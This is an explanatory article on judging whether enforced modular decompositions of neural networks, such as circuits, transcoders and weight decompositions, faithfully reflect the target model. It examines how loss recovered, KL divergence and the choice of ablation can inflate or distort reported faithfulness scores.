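# Faithfulness of Enforced Modular Decompositions of Neural Networks

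## What it means to force a network through modules

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers often propose that a network works through distinct modules, each with its own function. A common way to test such a proposal is to make the network compute only through those modules and measure how well it still performs. Good performance counts as support for the proposal, but how much depends on what else could have produced the same result.

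### Layers, activations, weights and loss

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting every negative number to zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights during training on a very large number of examples, after which they stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read both the weights and the activations to arbitrary precision, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that complete knowledge of these numbers does not readily turn into an understanding of what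 the whole system does with them.

Much of the work in this field concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each token that might come next. Most of them are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of activations for each token position, called the residual stream, and its layers work by adding to that list. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, each block of the network makes two additions to the stream h:

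h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how strongly to draw on the others, then adds a weighted mixture of the information stored there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer treats each position separately. It expands the list of activations, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the stream at any depth is the token's original encoding plus everything earlier layers have added. This makes transformers convenient to experiment on, because a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the network run as before.

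Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean the model was always certain and always right. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer transformer with about 67 million weights to a loss of 2.71, which is what a model would score if it always gave the correct token a probability of about one in fifteen.

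### Enforced decompositions

In an enforced decomposition, researchers make a network compute its output through a set of parts and a rule for combining them. The original network is the target model, and the resulting network is the decomposed model. Residual performance is the performance that the decomposed model retains.

A decomposition needs some restriction on its parts to rule out trivial solutions. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks (2026)* observes that copying the whole network several times and calling the copies modules would preserve its predictions but teach us nothing. The paper therefore requires different parts to rely on sufficiently distinct pieces of the network, and each part to be substantially smaller than the whole. Bushnaq and colleagues have the same worry about treating the target model as one big component, since the model would then count as a perfect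 decomposition of itself.

Researchers impose a decomposition in five main ways:

- They replace a layer with a trained stand-in that is easier to read, such as a transcoder, a module with few active units that predicts the layer's output from its input.
- They split the weights into pieces that add up to the originals, and give each piece a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep on a given input.
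- They swap activations, copying into one run the values that the network computed on another input, where the proposed account implies that the exchange should make no difference or should change the output in a particular way.
- They prune the network down to a circuit, a subset of its parts and connections, and ablate the rest by setting each discarded part to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input.
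- They train a network under a constraint from the start, for example by requiring it to predict a list of named concepts first and to compute its answer from those.

These methods keep very different amounts of the original network. Pruning and swapping use the target model's own weights. A stand-in layer uses new weights that researchers trained separately to imitate the old ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) therefore likens a model containing such layers to a model organism in biology, a manageable substitute that is informative about the real organism only so far as the two are alike. A network trained under a constraint has no unmodified original, so the question is whether its modules do the jobs their labels name.

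### The inference and its missing premise

The argument from residual performance usually takes this form:

1. The decomposed model computes its output only through the parts S.
2. The decomposed model performs nearly as well as the target model.
3. Therefore the target model computes its output through S.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises concern the inside of the decomposed model and the outputs of the two models, while the conclusion concerns the inside of the target model. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else would have preserved the performance. A good score supports the account only to the extent that such a score would have been unlikely if the account were false.

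Researchers have long relied on a version of this extra premise. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveyed how researchers evaluated explanations of language systems and found that many of the tests relied on an unstated assumption. The paper named it the "Model Assumption" and defined it as the claim that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It documented the assumption but left the question of its validity for later.

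The "if and only if" makes two claims. The first, that the same reasoning leads to the same predictions, is close to a truism, and it lets researchers reject a decomposition that fails to reproduce the target model's outputs. Even this needs some care, because a crude ablation can break a network that the proposed account describes correctly, and a replacement may fail merely because it was badly trained. The argument depends on the second claim, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, which is false in general. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list, so the list does not show which one was used. Bushnaq and colleagues accept only the first claim when they call good reconstruction a necessary but insufficient condition for having found the real mechanisms.

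The set of parts that preserves performance may also not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once (2025)* reports cases in which several circuits replicate a model's behaviour with zero error, and in which a single circuit has several valid interpretations. If S and a different set of parts both preserve performance perfectly, the argument above applies equally well to each. A researcher who applied it only to the first set she found would have no sign that anything was wrong.

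The missing premise is more plausible when an experiment constrains the decomposed model more tightly. Olah notes that a decomposed model has much less room to compute differently from the target model when it must reproduce the target's activations after every layer than when it must match only the final output. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must agree after each step are probably the same program. But Olah also constructs a case where the decomposed model diverges despite the layer-by-layer constraint, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that the premise holds.

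### An example with odd and even sums

In an invented example, a target model receives two whole numbers, adds them, caps the sum at 20 and outputs whether the result is odd or even. Its test set is all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9. A researcher knows that a sum is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other even, and she proposes that the network works this way. She builds a decomposed model with two modules, each of which receives one of the numbers and passes on one bit, 1 for odd and 0 for even. A final unit outputs "odd" if the two bits differ.

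| Inputs | Sum in the target model | Sum after the cap | Target output | Bits from the modules | Decomposed output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 8 | 15 | 15 | odd | 1, 0 | odd |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 7 | odd | 1, 0 | odd |
| 4 and 3 | 7 | 7 | odd | 0, 1 | odd |
| 15 and 8 | 23 | 20 | even | 1, 0 | odd |

Two digits add up to 18 at most, so the cap never applies on the test set and the models agree on all 100 pairs. Any score that compares their answers will be perfect, and more test data cannot help because the set already contains every pair of digits. On 15 and 8, however, the target model outputs "even" and the modules output "odd". Even a wider test could make the proposal look quite good, since the two models agree on 226 of the 256 pairs of numbers from 0 to 15, or about 88%.

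The decomposed model is behaviourally faithful on pairs of digits, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the target model on those inputs. It is not mechanistically faithful, because its parts do not carry out the same internal computation. The target model adds first and never works out whether each number is odd. After the addition, it holds the value 7 for both "3 and 4" and "4 and 3", so the two bits that the modular account depends on, which record whether each number is odd, cannot be recovered from that value.

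The two models perform the same task on digits but differ at the level of the algorithm, a term Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the neuroscientist David Marr. They call agreement at this level "explanatory faithfulness" and define it in a way that can be measured. An explanation has it to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. The parity modules fail this test on the digits themselves, so comparing internal values reveals the difference without anyone having to try 15 and 8.

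Matching activations is a harder test than matching outputs, but a decomposed model can pass it too easily. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for parts of a language model, then added corrections for each prompt they studied so that its activations and outputs matched the original's exactly. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They define mechanistic faithfulness as whether both models respond alike when a researcher disturbs their activations, so it also covers what the network would do under conditions other than the original run.

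*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) stresses that both kinds of faithfulness hold only relative to a choice of inputs, and adds that a limit on the error in a model's final outputs guarantees only the behavioural kind. The parity account is adequate for someone who will only use the network on digits and only wants to predict its answers, but not for someone who wants to know what happens on larger numbers or to find and edit the "first number is odd" signal.

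A third use of "faithful" can cause confusion. In work that splits up weights, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models (2025)* uses it to mean that the pieces add up to the original weights. This constraint is useful, but many different sets of pieces have the same sum, so meeting it does not show which set corresponds to the network's own mechanisms.

### Rival explanations for residual performance

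A decomposed model can perform well for several reasons other than the decomposition being correct, and more than one of them can apply in the same experiment.

- The score may be lenient, so that a model can do well on it while differing from the target model in ways that matter.
- The replacement may have learned a new computation of its own, as the parity modules did.
- An unexplained remainder may carry the performance, for instance when researchers add back an error term, the part of the original activation that the replacement failed to reproduce.
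- Errors may cancel, with two parts that are each wrong offsetting one another before the output.
- The search for parts may have found its own solution, assembling from the target model's many pieces a working combination that the target model does not use.
- Other parts may compensate for an ablated one, which makes a part that normally matters look dispensable.
- Modules may leak, passing each other information that the stated meaning of their interface does not allow for.
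- Random parts of the same size and number might have preserved the performance equally well.

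## How preserved performance is measured

A score can be too lenient to support a decomposition, depending on what it compares. Some scores compare the decomposed model's answers with the correct ones, while others compare them with the target model's. Many are also scaled from 0% to 100%, so they depend heavily on what the researchers counted as 0%.

### Accuracy, agreement and KL divergence

Task accuracy is the share of inputs that a model answers correctly. A decomposed model can match the target model's accuracy and still give different answers. Suppose both models are 90% accurate on 100 inputs with two possible answers. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on every input. If the target model gets inputs 1 to 10 wrong and the decomposed model gets inputs 11 to 20 wrong, they disagree on 20% of inputs. This is the maximum, because they can only disagree where at least one of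 them is wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 18% of inputs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so two models can have the same accuracy even if they have nothing in common except being good at the task.

Agreement with the target model's top prediction avoids this problem. It is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first, regardless of the probability each assigns to it. A target model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% therefore agrees with a decomposed model that gives it 51%, while a shift from 51% to 49% counts as a disagreement. Agreement can also be high for a program that ignores its input. If the target model answers "no" on 74% of inputs, a program that always outputs "no" agrees with it 74% of the time.

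KL divergence uses all the probabilities. For a single input, with p for the target model's probabilities and q for the decomposed model's, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible output y and the logarithm is natural. If the target model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the decomposed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, even though both models rank the same answer first. Swapping the two models gives 0.31, so researchers need to state which one comes first. KL divergence also has no upper limit, which makes a value like 0.23 hard to judge by itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore gives readers some easier numbers alongside it, including top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy and the average probability of the correct token.

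Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the target model splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the decomposed model splits it evenly between "cat" and "tax". If the next token is "cat", both models have a loss of 0.69, even though the KL divergence between them is infinite.

Causal scrubbing, a procedure that tests a hypothesis by swapping in activations from other inputs, uses loss anyway. The write-up argued that an explanation of a model's full output would also have to account for its noise, and that even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, has outputs that would then need explaining. A reader objected with the example of a network that has learned sin(x) but is scored on data where the correct answer is always 0. Replacing its output with cos(x) leaves the average squared error the same, so the score would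 show perfect recovery for a different function. The reply was that matching outputs is also an incomplete test, since an explanation can leave out contributions that cancel inside the network and still produce the right outputs. That is true, but it doesn't make loss evidence of behavioural faithfulness, which by definition requires a comparison with the target model's outputs.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

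A raw increase in loss is also hard to judge, so researchers often convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − decomposed loss) / (baseline loss − target loss)

A decomposed model scores 100% if its loss equals the target model's and 0% if its loss equals the baseline loss. The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In work on sparse autoencoders, the baseline usually comes from zero ablation. For example, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures a language model's loss on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens with its activations untouched, with the autoencoder's reconstruction replacing the residual stream at one layer, and with zeros replacing it.

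Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, pointed out that this makes the baseline loss so high that even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage. Their autoencoder for GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million directions, scored 98.2%. They thought a more informative measure was the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted. This was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

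Scores that cluster near the top of the scale also do little to separate good decompositions from bad ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), loss recovered stays between about 0.92 and 0.98 across autoencoders trained on different amounts and selections of data. The same autoencoders range from 0.34 to 0.89 on a score for avoiding absorption, in which a narrow dictionary entry takes over cases that a general one should cover.

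### Why 97% and 9.4% can both be correct

The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed shows how far apart the two measures can be. They split its weights into pieces and estimated how important each piece was for each token. When they set every piece's mask to its estimated importance, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99. The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a program that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of log(50,277), or about 10.83. With that program as the baseline,

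loss recovered = (10.83 − 2.99) / (10.83 − 2.71) = 7.84 / 8.12 ≈ 97%

Bushnaq and colleagues instead reported "pretraining compute recovered", which they define as the share of its training the target model had completed when its loss matched the decomposed model's. That share was 9.4%.

Training reduces loss very unevenly. The target model's loss fell from roughly that of uniform guessing to 2.99 in the first 9.4% of training, then by only another 0.28 in the remaining 90.6%. The loss recovered metric counts each unit of loss equally, while the pretraining compute recovered metric weights each unit by the training needed to achieve it. The two metrics differ just as much for the other ways of setting the masks. The table excludes the part of the weights that the pieces don't account for, and its percentages of loss recovered are calculated from the reported losses.

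| How the masks are set | Loss | Loss recovered, against uniform guessing | Pretraining compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal to 1 | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Drawn at random between the estimated importance and 1 | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Equal to the estimated importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| 1 if the estimated importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

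In the top row, a loss increase of only 0.01 corresponds to more than a sixth of the training. The 97% is reasonable evidence that the pieces capture the broad regularities of text, but the 9.4% is a more relevant warning for anyone who wants to explain what the network learned late in training. The same result also means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) falls from about one in 15 to about one in 20.

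Pretraining compute recovered has its own weaknesses. If the target model had trained for twice as long and hardly improved, the same decomposed loss would have scored about half as much, with no change in the quality of the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with the 10% for GPT-4, but caution that the comparison assumes both target models made similarly good use of their training. The definitions also differ slightly, since Gao and colleagues ask how much compute it would take to train a model to a given loss, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues look up that loss on the target model's own training curve. A decomposed model may also behave differently from a partly trained network with the same loss, because it may have lost abilities that the network learned early and kept others that it learned late.

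### A score that a constant guess would beat

An unsuitable baseline can make a decomposed model look good when it does worse than a program that ignores its input. This happened in a test of causal scrubbing on a small transformer trained to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Under the most complete hypothesis tested, two of the model's attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, check whether the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and a third checks whether every open bracket is matched by a closed one later in the string.

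For their baseline, they took the network's own outputs and shuffled them among the inputs. The network is almost always right and extremely confident, so the shuffled outputs are often wrong with extreme confidence, which loss punishes heavily. A program that knows only that 26% of the strings are balanced, and assigns that probability every time, does far better:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
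| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | 0.0003 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Constant guess of 26% balanced | 0.573 | 74% | 87% |
| Model decomposed by the full hypothesis | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Target model's outputs, shuffled | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

The accuracy and percentage for the constant guess can be calculated from the other figures. The researchers acknowledged the problem in a comment. At one point, the comment gives the loss recovered for their final result as 80%, but their results table and the formula both give 72% for a loss of 1.22. If the constant guess were the baseline, the score would be about −113%. Five of the nine hypotheses they tested gave a higher loss than the constant guess.

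The researchers replied that the explanation was still meaningful. The decomposed model inherits the target model's extreme confidence, so its mistakes add heavily to its loss, and they expected that rescaling and shifting its outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. Its accuracy of 82%, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", suggests that it retains some information about the brackets. The researchers also conceded that they should have included the constant guess in their table. A critic answered that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification. One of the researchers later wrote that they were confused about how to interpret the numbers that causal scrubbing produces.

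The researchers chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and someone who knew nothing about that would have to treat its outputs as unrelated to its inputs. They described the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing hypotheses. It works for that, but it is a poor guide to how much of the network a single hypothesis explains.

### How the choice of ablation moves the score

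Ablation can affect a score twice. It often supplies the baseline, and in a test of a circuit it also produces the decomposed model, because researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula with the same structure as loss recovered:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score of the empty circuit) / (score of the full model − score of the empty circuit)

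The empty circuit is the network with every component set to its average value, which is called mean ablation. Researchers can instead use zero ablation or resample ablation, which takes the value from another input drawn at random. Counterfactual and optimal ablation need more preparation. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the names in a sentence. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least damages the network's outputs on the task.

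*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much such choices matter for a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit is supposed to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary". The score is the difference between the logits (the raw numbers that a language model converts into probabilities) of the right and wrong names in the ablated model, divided by the same difference in the full model. The researchers who discovered the circuit had obtained 87% by mean-ablating the components outside it, while keeping track of which word positions each component was supposed to work on.

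Miller and colleagues varied how they tested a fixed circuit. Ablating individual connections between components raised the scores substantially, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Resampling gave lower scores than using averages, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components. Ignoring word positions also lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Using more sentences to compute the averages raised the scores.

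They think the ablation partly determines the task, so they do not treat this as measurement noise. Mean ablation averages over many sentences of the same form, which deletes what varies between them, such as which name appears twice, but preserves what they share, including that a name should come next. Zero ablation deletes both. A circuit tested with zero ablation must therefore include the parts that determine that a name is needed, whereas a circuit tested with mean ablation only needs the parts that determine which name.

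A simpler example is a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues made by compiling a known program into weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but resampling it changes nothing, so whether it belongs in the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this network because the answer key was based on zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resampling. When the key matched the methods' ablation and all three methods were set to ablate connections, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

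In the same year, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two kinds of damage that an ablation can do. It deletes information that the component carried, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. If a component's activation comes from a sentence about Tom, later parts of the network may start to act as though Tom were in the present one. Only the deletion shows how much the component matters. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by choosing the constant

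a* = argmin over a of the average of L( M(x, a), M(x) )

where M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No other replacement that carries no information about the input can do less damage on average. On the task with John and Mary, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation for the median component, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. On Li and Janson's reading, most of the damage that the older methods measured came from spoofing.

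The effect on circuits was also large. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had a KL divergence from the full model 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. But some of this advantage must come from fitting the constants to the task, since the constants can supply anything useful that is the same for every sentence. A good score under optimal ablation is therefore evidence that the circuit handles what varies between inputs, but weaker evidence about the rest of the computation.

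The developers of causal scrubbing prefer resampling for nearly the opposite reason. An average may be a value the network never produces, and any constant removes variation the network may rely on. They imagine a network with a backup component that takes over only when the main one is off. Zeroing the main component would activate the backup and make the main one look useless, while giving it a value from another input would reveal its influence. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges it is a weaker test. In early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy.

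More recent results suggest that changing the type of ablation can change scores without changing the comparisons drawn from them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for six tasks in five language models with zero ablation. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) evaluates ways of finding backup components on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating components one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, and about 0.70 with resampled values or random noise. The paper's own method scored higher under all four, between 0.94 and 0.97.

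In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), keeping only a comparison set of attention heads and zeroing the others sometimes preserved more accuracy than keeping only the proposed circuit, yet removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The researchers suggest that the zeroed heads may have been redundant or may even have interfered with the task. Because of such results, some researchers now directly measure how the result depends on the intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) holds a set of heads fixed and compares the effect of removing them with the effect of copying activations in either direction between two runs.

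### Opposite errors on individual inputs

A score near 100% can also result from large errors that cancel out when averaged. Suppose the target model prefers the right name by 4 logits on each of two sentences, and the decomposed model prefers it by 8 on one and by 0 on the other. Both models average 4 logits, although the decomposed model is off by 4 on each sentence.

Miller and colleagues found this pattern in the circuit with John and Mary. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They argue that the average for a circuit like this is good at least partly because very high scores balance very low ones. When the full model barely prefers the right name in a sentence, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the percentage can be enormous.

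The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. If the target model's preferences on two sentences are 10 and 1 logits, and the decomposed model's are 8 and 2, dividing the decomposed model's average by the target's gives 5/5.5, or 91%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. The original 87% came from dividing averages, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores when they averaged percentages instead.

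*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) prevents opposite errors from cancelling by taking the absolute or squared difference between the two models on each input before averaging. KL divergence computed separately for each input also prevents cancellation, because it is never negative. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses two scores across a range of circuit sizes. The first rewards task performance, so a circuit that prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model gets extra credit. The second measures distance from the full model and, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), is best at 0, where the circuit's preference for the right answer equals the full model's. The second score therefore penalises exaggerated preferences, but opposite errors can still cancel if the preferences are averaged over many inputs.

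Loss has the same weakness. An average increase of 0.28 could come from a small increase on every token, or from an increase of 5.6 on one token in twenty and no change on the rest. Some tokens may also become easier to predict, which lowers the average loss even though the decomposed model's predictions on those tokens have moved further from the target model's.

### What a report should state

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, to say which task they expect the circuit to perform, and to evaluate the worst case as well as the average. A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

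- The baseline, with its raw loss and those of the target and decomposed models, so that anyone can recompute the percentage. The loss of a constant guess belongs beside them.
- The ablation, including the replacement value, the inputs it came from, and whether it applied to whole components or single connections. Results under a second kind of ablation would show how much the score depends on the first.
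- The data, meaning which inputs the researchers used to find the parts, which they used to test them, and how many there were.
- The spread over individual inputs, such as the middle half of the scores and the worst few per cent, together with the order in which the researchers averaged and divided.

For the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the first three items can be reported in two sentences: "With each mask equal to its estimated importance and the leftover weights excluded, loss on the validation data rose from 2.71 to 2.99. Uniform guessing would give 10.83, and the target model passed 2.99 after 9.4% of its training." The fourth item needs a histogram of the change in loss per token, which would show whether the 0.28 increase is spread across all text or concentrated in a few kinds that the pieces fail to explain.

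## Tests that replace layers with learned, readable parts

MLP layers are hard to read because most of their units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a replacement whose units each respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas, and then run the network with the replacement in place. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.

### How the stand-ins learn

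Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders all work in two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list z that consists mostly of zeros. A decoder then adds up one direction for each nonzero entry:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Other versions use a threshold or add a term to the training loss that penalizes the size of the entries. Researchers try to read these entries, which are called features. Features usually far outnumber the entries of x. One set of transcoders for a small language model has 163,840 features for activations of length 1,024.

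The three kinds of stand-in differ in what the output has to match. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce the activation it was given, so training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the output. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and has to predict what the layer will output:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖²

A cross-layer transcoder has one encoder per layer, and the features it finds at one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. In the notation of Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, the prediction for layer j is

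ŷ_j = z_1 W^(1→j) + z_2 W^(2→j) + … + z_j W^(j→j)

and training minimises the sum of ‖ŷ_j − y_j‖² over all layers, where y_j is the true output of MLP layer j. A 12-layer network therefore needs 12 encoders and 78 decoders. An ordinary transcoder is the special case that keeps only the last term.

To insert a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the network up to the chosen point, swap the activation for its reconstruction and let the run continue. A transcoder takes over the layer itself, so the second update of the residual stream changes from h″ = h′ + MLP(h′) to

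h″ = h′ + T(h′)

An autoencoder that reconstructs an MLP layer's output still needs the original layer to compute that output, so preserved performance is evidence only that the autoencoder describes the output well. Olah considers it fairly safe to use an autoencoder to describe what an activation contains, because the description may be awkward but not misleading. A transcoder is meant to describe the layer's computation, but it can have readable features and a small error and still get from input to output in a different way from the layer it replaces.

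Predicting an output is also no harder in practice than reconstructing it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders, which predict the output, and autoencoders, which reconstruct it, on three blocks of an image generator, with the same architecture and training settings. The transcoders matched or slightly outperformed the autoencoders in the trade-off between few active features and low error.

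### One layer, every layer, or a single prompt

In the mildest test, researchers replace one layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. In a full replacement, they replace every MLP layer, so later replacements receive activations that earlier ones have distorted. Even then, they usually keep the original attention layers.

A local replacement applies to a single prompt. Researchers first run the target model on that prompt and store its attention patterns, the scaling factors from its normalisation steps and the output of every MLP layer. They then build a new model that uses the stored attention patterns and scaling factors. In place of each MLP layer, it has the transcoder plus an error term:

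e = MLP(x₀) − T(x₀)

where x₀ is the layer's input on this prompt. The replaced layer outputs

T(x₀) + e = T(x₀) + MLP(x₀) − T(x₀) = MLP(x₀)

which is exactly what the original layer would have output. The next layer therefore receives the same input as before, its stored attention pattern is the one it would have computed anyway, and the same argument applies again at every layer up to the final output.

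The transcoder cancels out of this equation, so its quality doesn't affect the result. Suppose an MLP layer outputs (3, 1). A good transcoder might predict (2.9, 1.1), leaving an error term of (0.1, −0.1). A useless transcoder that always predicts (0, 0) leaves an error term of (3, 1). Both local models reproduce the target model perfectly, so the match is no evidence that either transcoder is accurate.

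Researchers build local models for a different purpose. Once the attention patterns, the scaling factors and the set of active features are fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. The value that determines whether a chosen feature is active then splits exactly into a sum:

value = constant + contributions from earlier features + contributions from error terms + contributions from the input

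The result is an attribution graph, which records how strongly each source influenced the chosen feature. The share of influence that comes from error terms would be large for the useless transcoder and small for the good one. Mazur and colleagues simplify their graphs by dropping weak sources but keep all the error terms, so a reader can still see how much the features leave unexplained.

Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information came from an earlier word but not why the network attended to that word.

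### Why 98.7% and "about half" are not comparable

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figure for agreement between a replacement model and its target. It studies AI assistants in which a language model extracts facts from a conversation, decides what to do with each stored fact and later answers questions from the store. The study used transcoders for every MLP layer of four Qwen-3 models. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model's top prediction matched the target model's 98.7% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues, who replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, are usually cited for a much lower figure, about half of prompts.

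The higher agreement doesn't show that transcoders became twice as good in a year, because agreement was probably easier to achieve in this test than at an arbitrary point in ordinary text. Each prompt contributed a single prediction, made just after a fixed opening that sets up the answer. In the task of managing stored facts, the expected answer was one of four words: add, update, delete or none. The test used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so the average of 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150, and the 97.3% for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters corresponds to 146.

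Mao and colleagues also don't say whether they used error terms or frozen attention when they measured agreement, although the local models they use to trace circuits have both. If they used both, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and the two mismatches would come from rounding. If they used neither, the transcoders did reproduce these predictions, which is impressive for this narrow set of prompts. The average KL divergence is tiny (0.0004), but that doesn't show which case is correct.

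One of their conclusions depends on whether the features or the error terms produced the 98.7% agreement. In the smallest model, they set the ten most important features for each task to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random features from the same layers. For managing facts, the change in the probability of the model's answer differed by 0.259. For extracting facts and answering from them, it differed by only 0.004 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. They infer that the small model has no detectable circuit for those two tasks, and cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But if the error terms produced that agreement, the relevant computation could be in them, where zeroing features would not affect it. They limit the claim to the MLP computation that their features trace, so it leaves open what attention contributes.

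A fair comparison with the lower figure would need the same prompts, positions and treatment of errors, ideally in the same model. The replacement layers also differ, since one study used a separate transcoder for each layer and the other let features contribute across layers.

### Errors that build up through a vision model

Chatzoudis and colleagues show more directly what happens as more layers are replaced. They used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. Its vision transformer cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds one summary token whose final activation represents the whole image. They trained the cross-layer transcoders on CLIP's own activations, but in the test each stand-in received the output of the earlier ones.

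The table gives the accuracy for the version with larger patches, when each layer keeps its 128 strongest features.

| MLP layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 43.10% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 43.10% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 41.34% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 39.12% | 68.90% |
| All 12, for the summary token only | 61.74% | 43.36% | 80.86% |

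The stand-ins reproduced about 90% of the variance in the layers' outputs on average, yet replacing all the layers lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points on two of the three datasets. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate, because stand-ins trained on clean inputs receive distorted ones in the test and distort them further. Performance drops much less when the replacement starts late in the network, where the errors pass through fewer layers.

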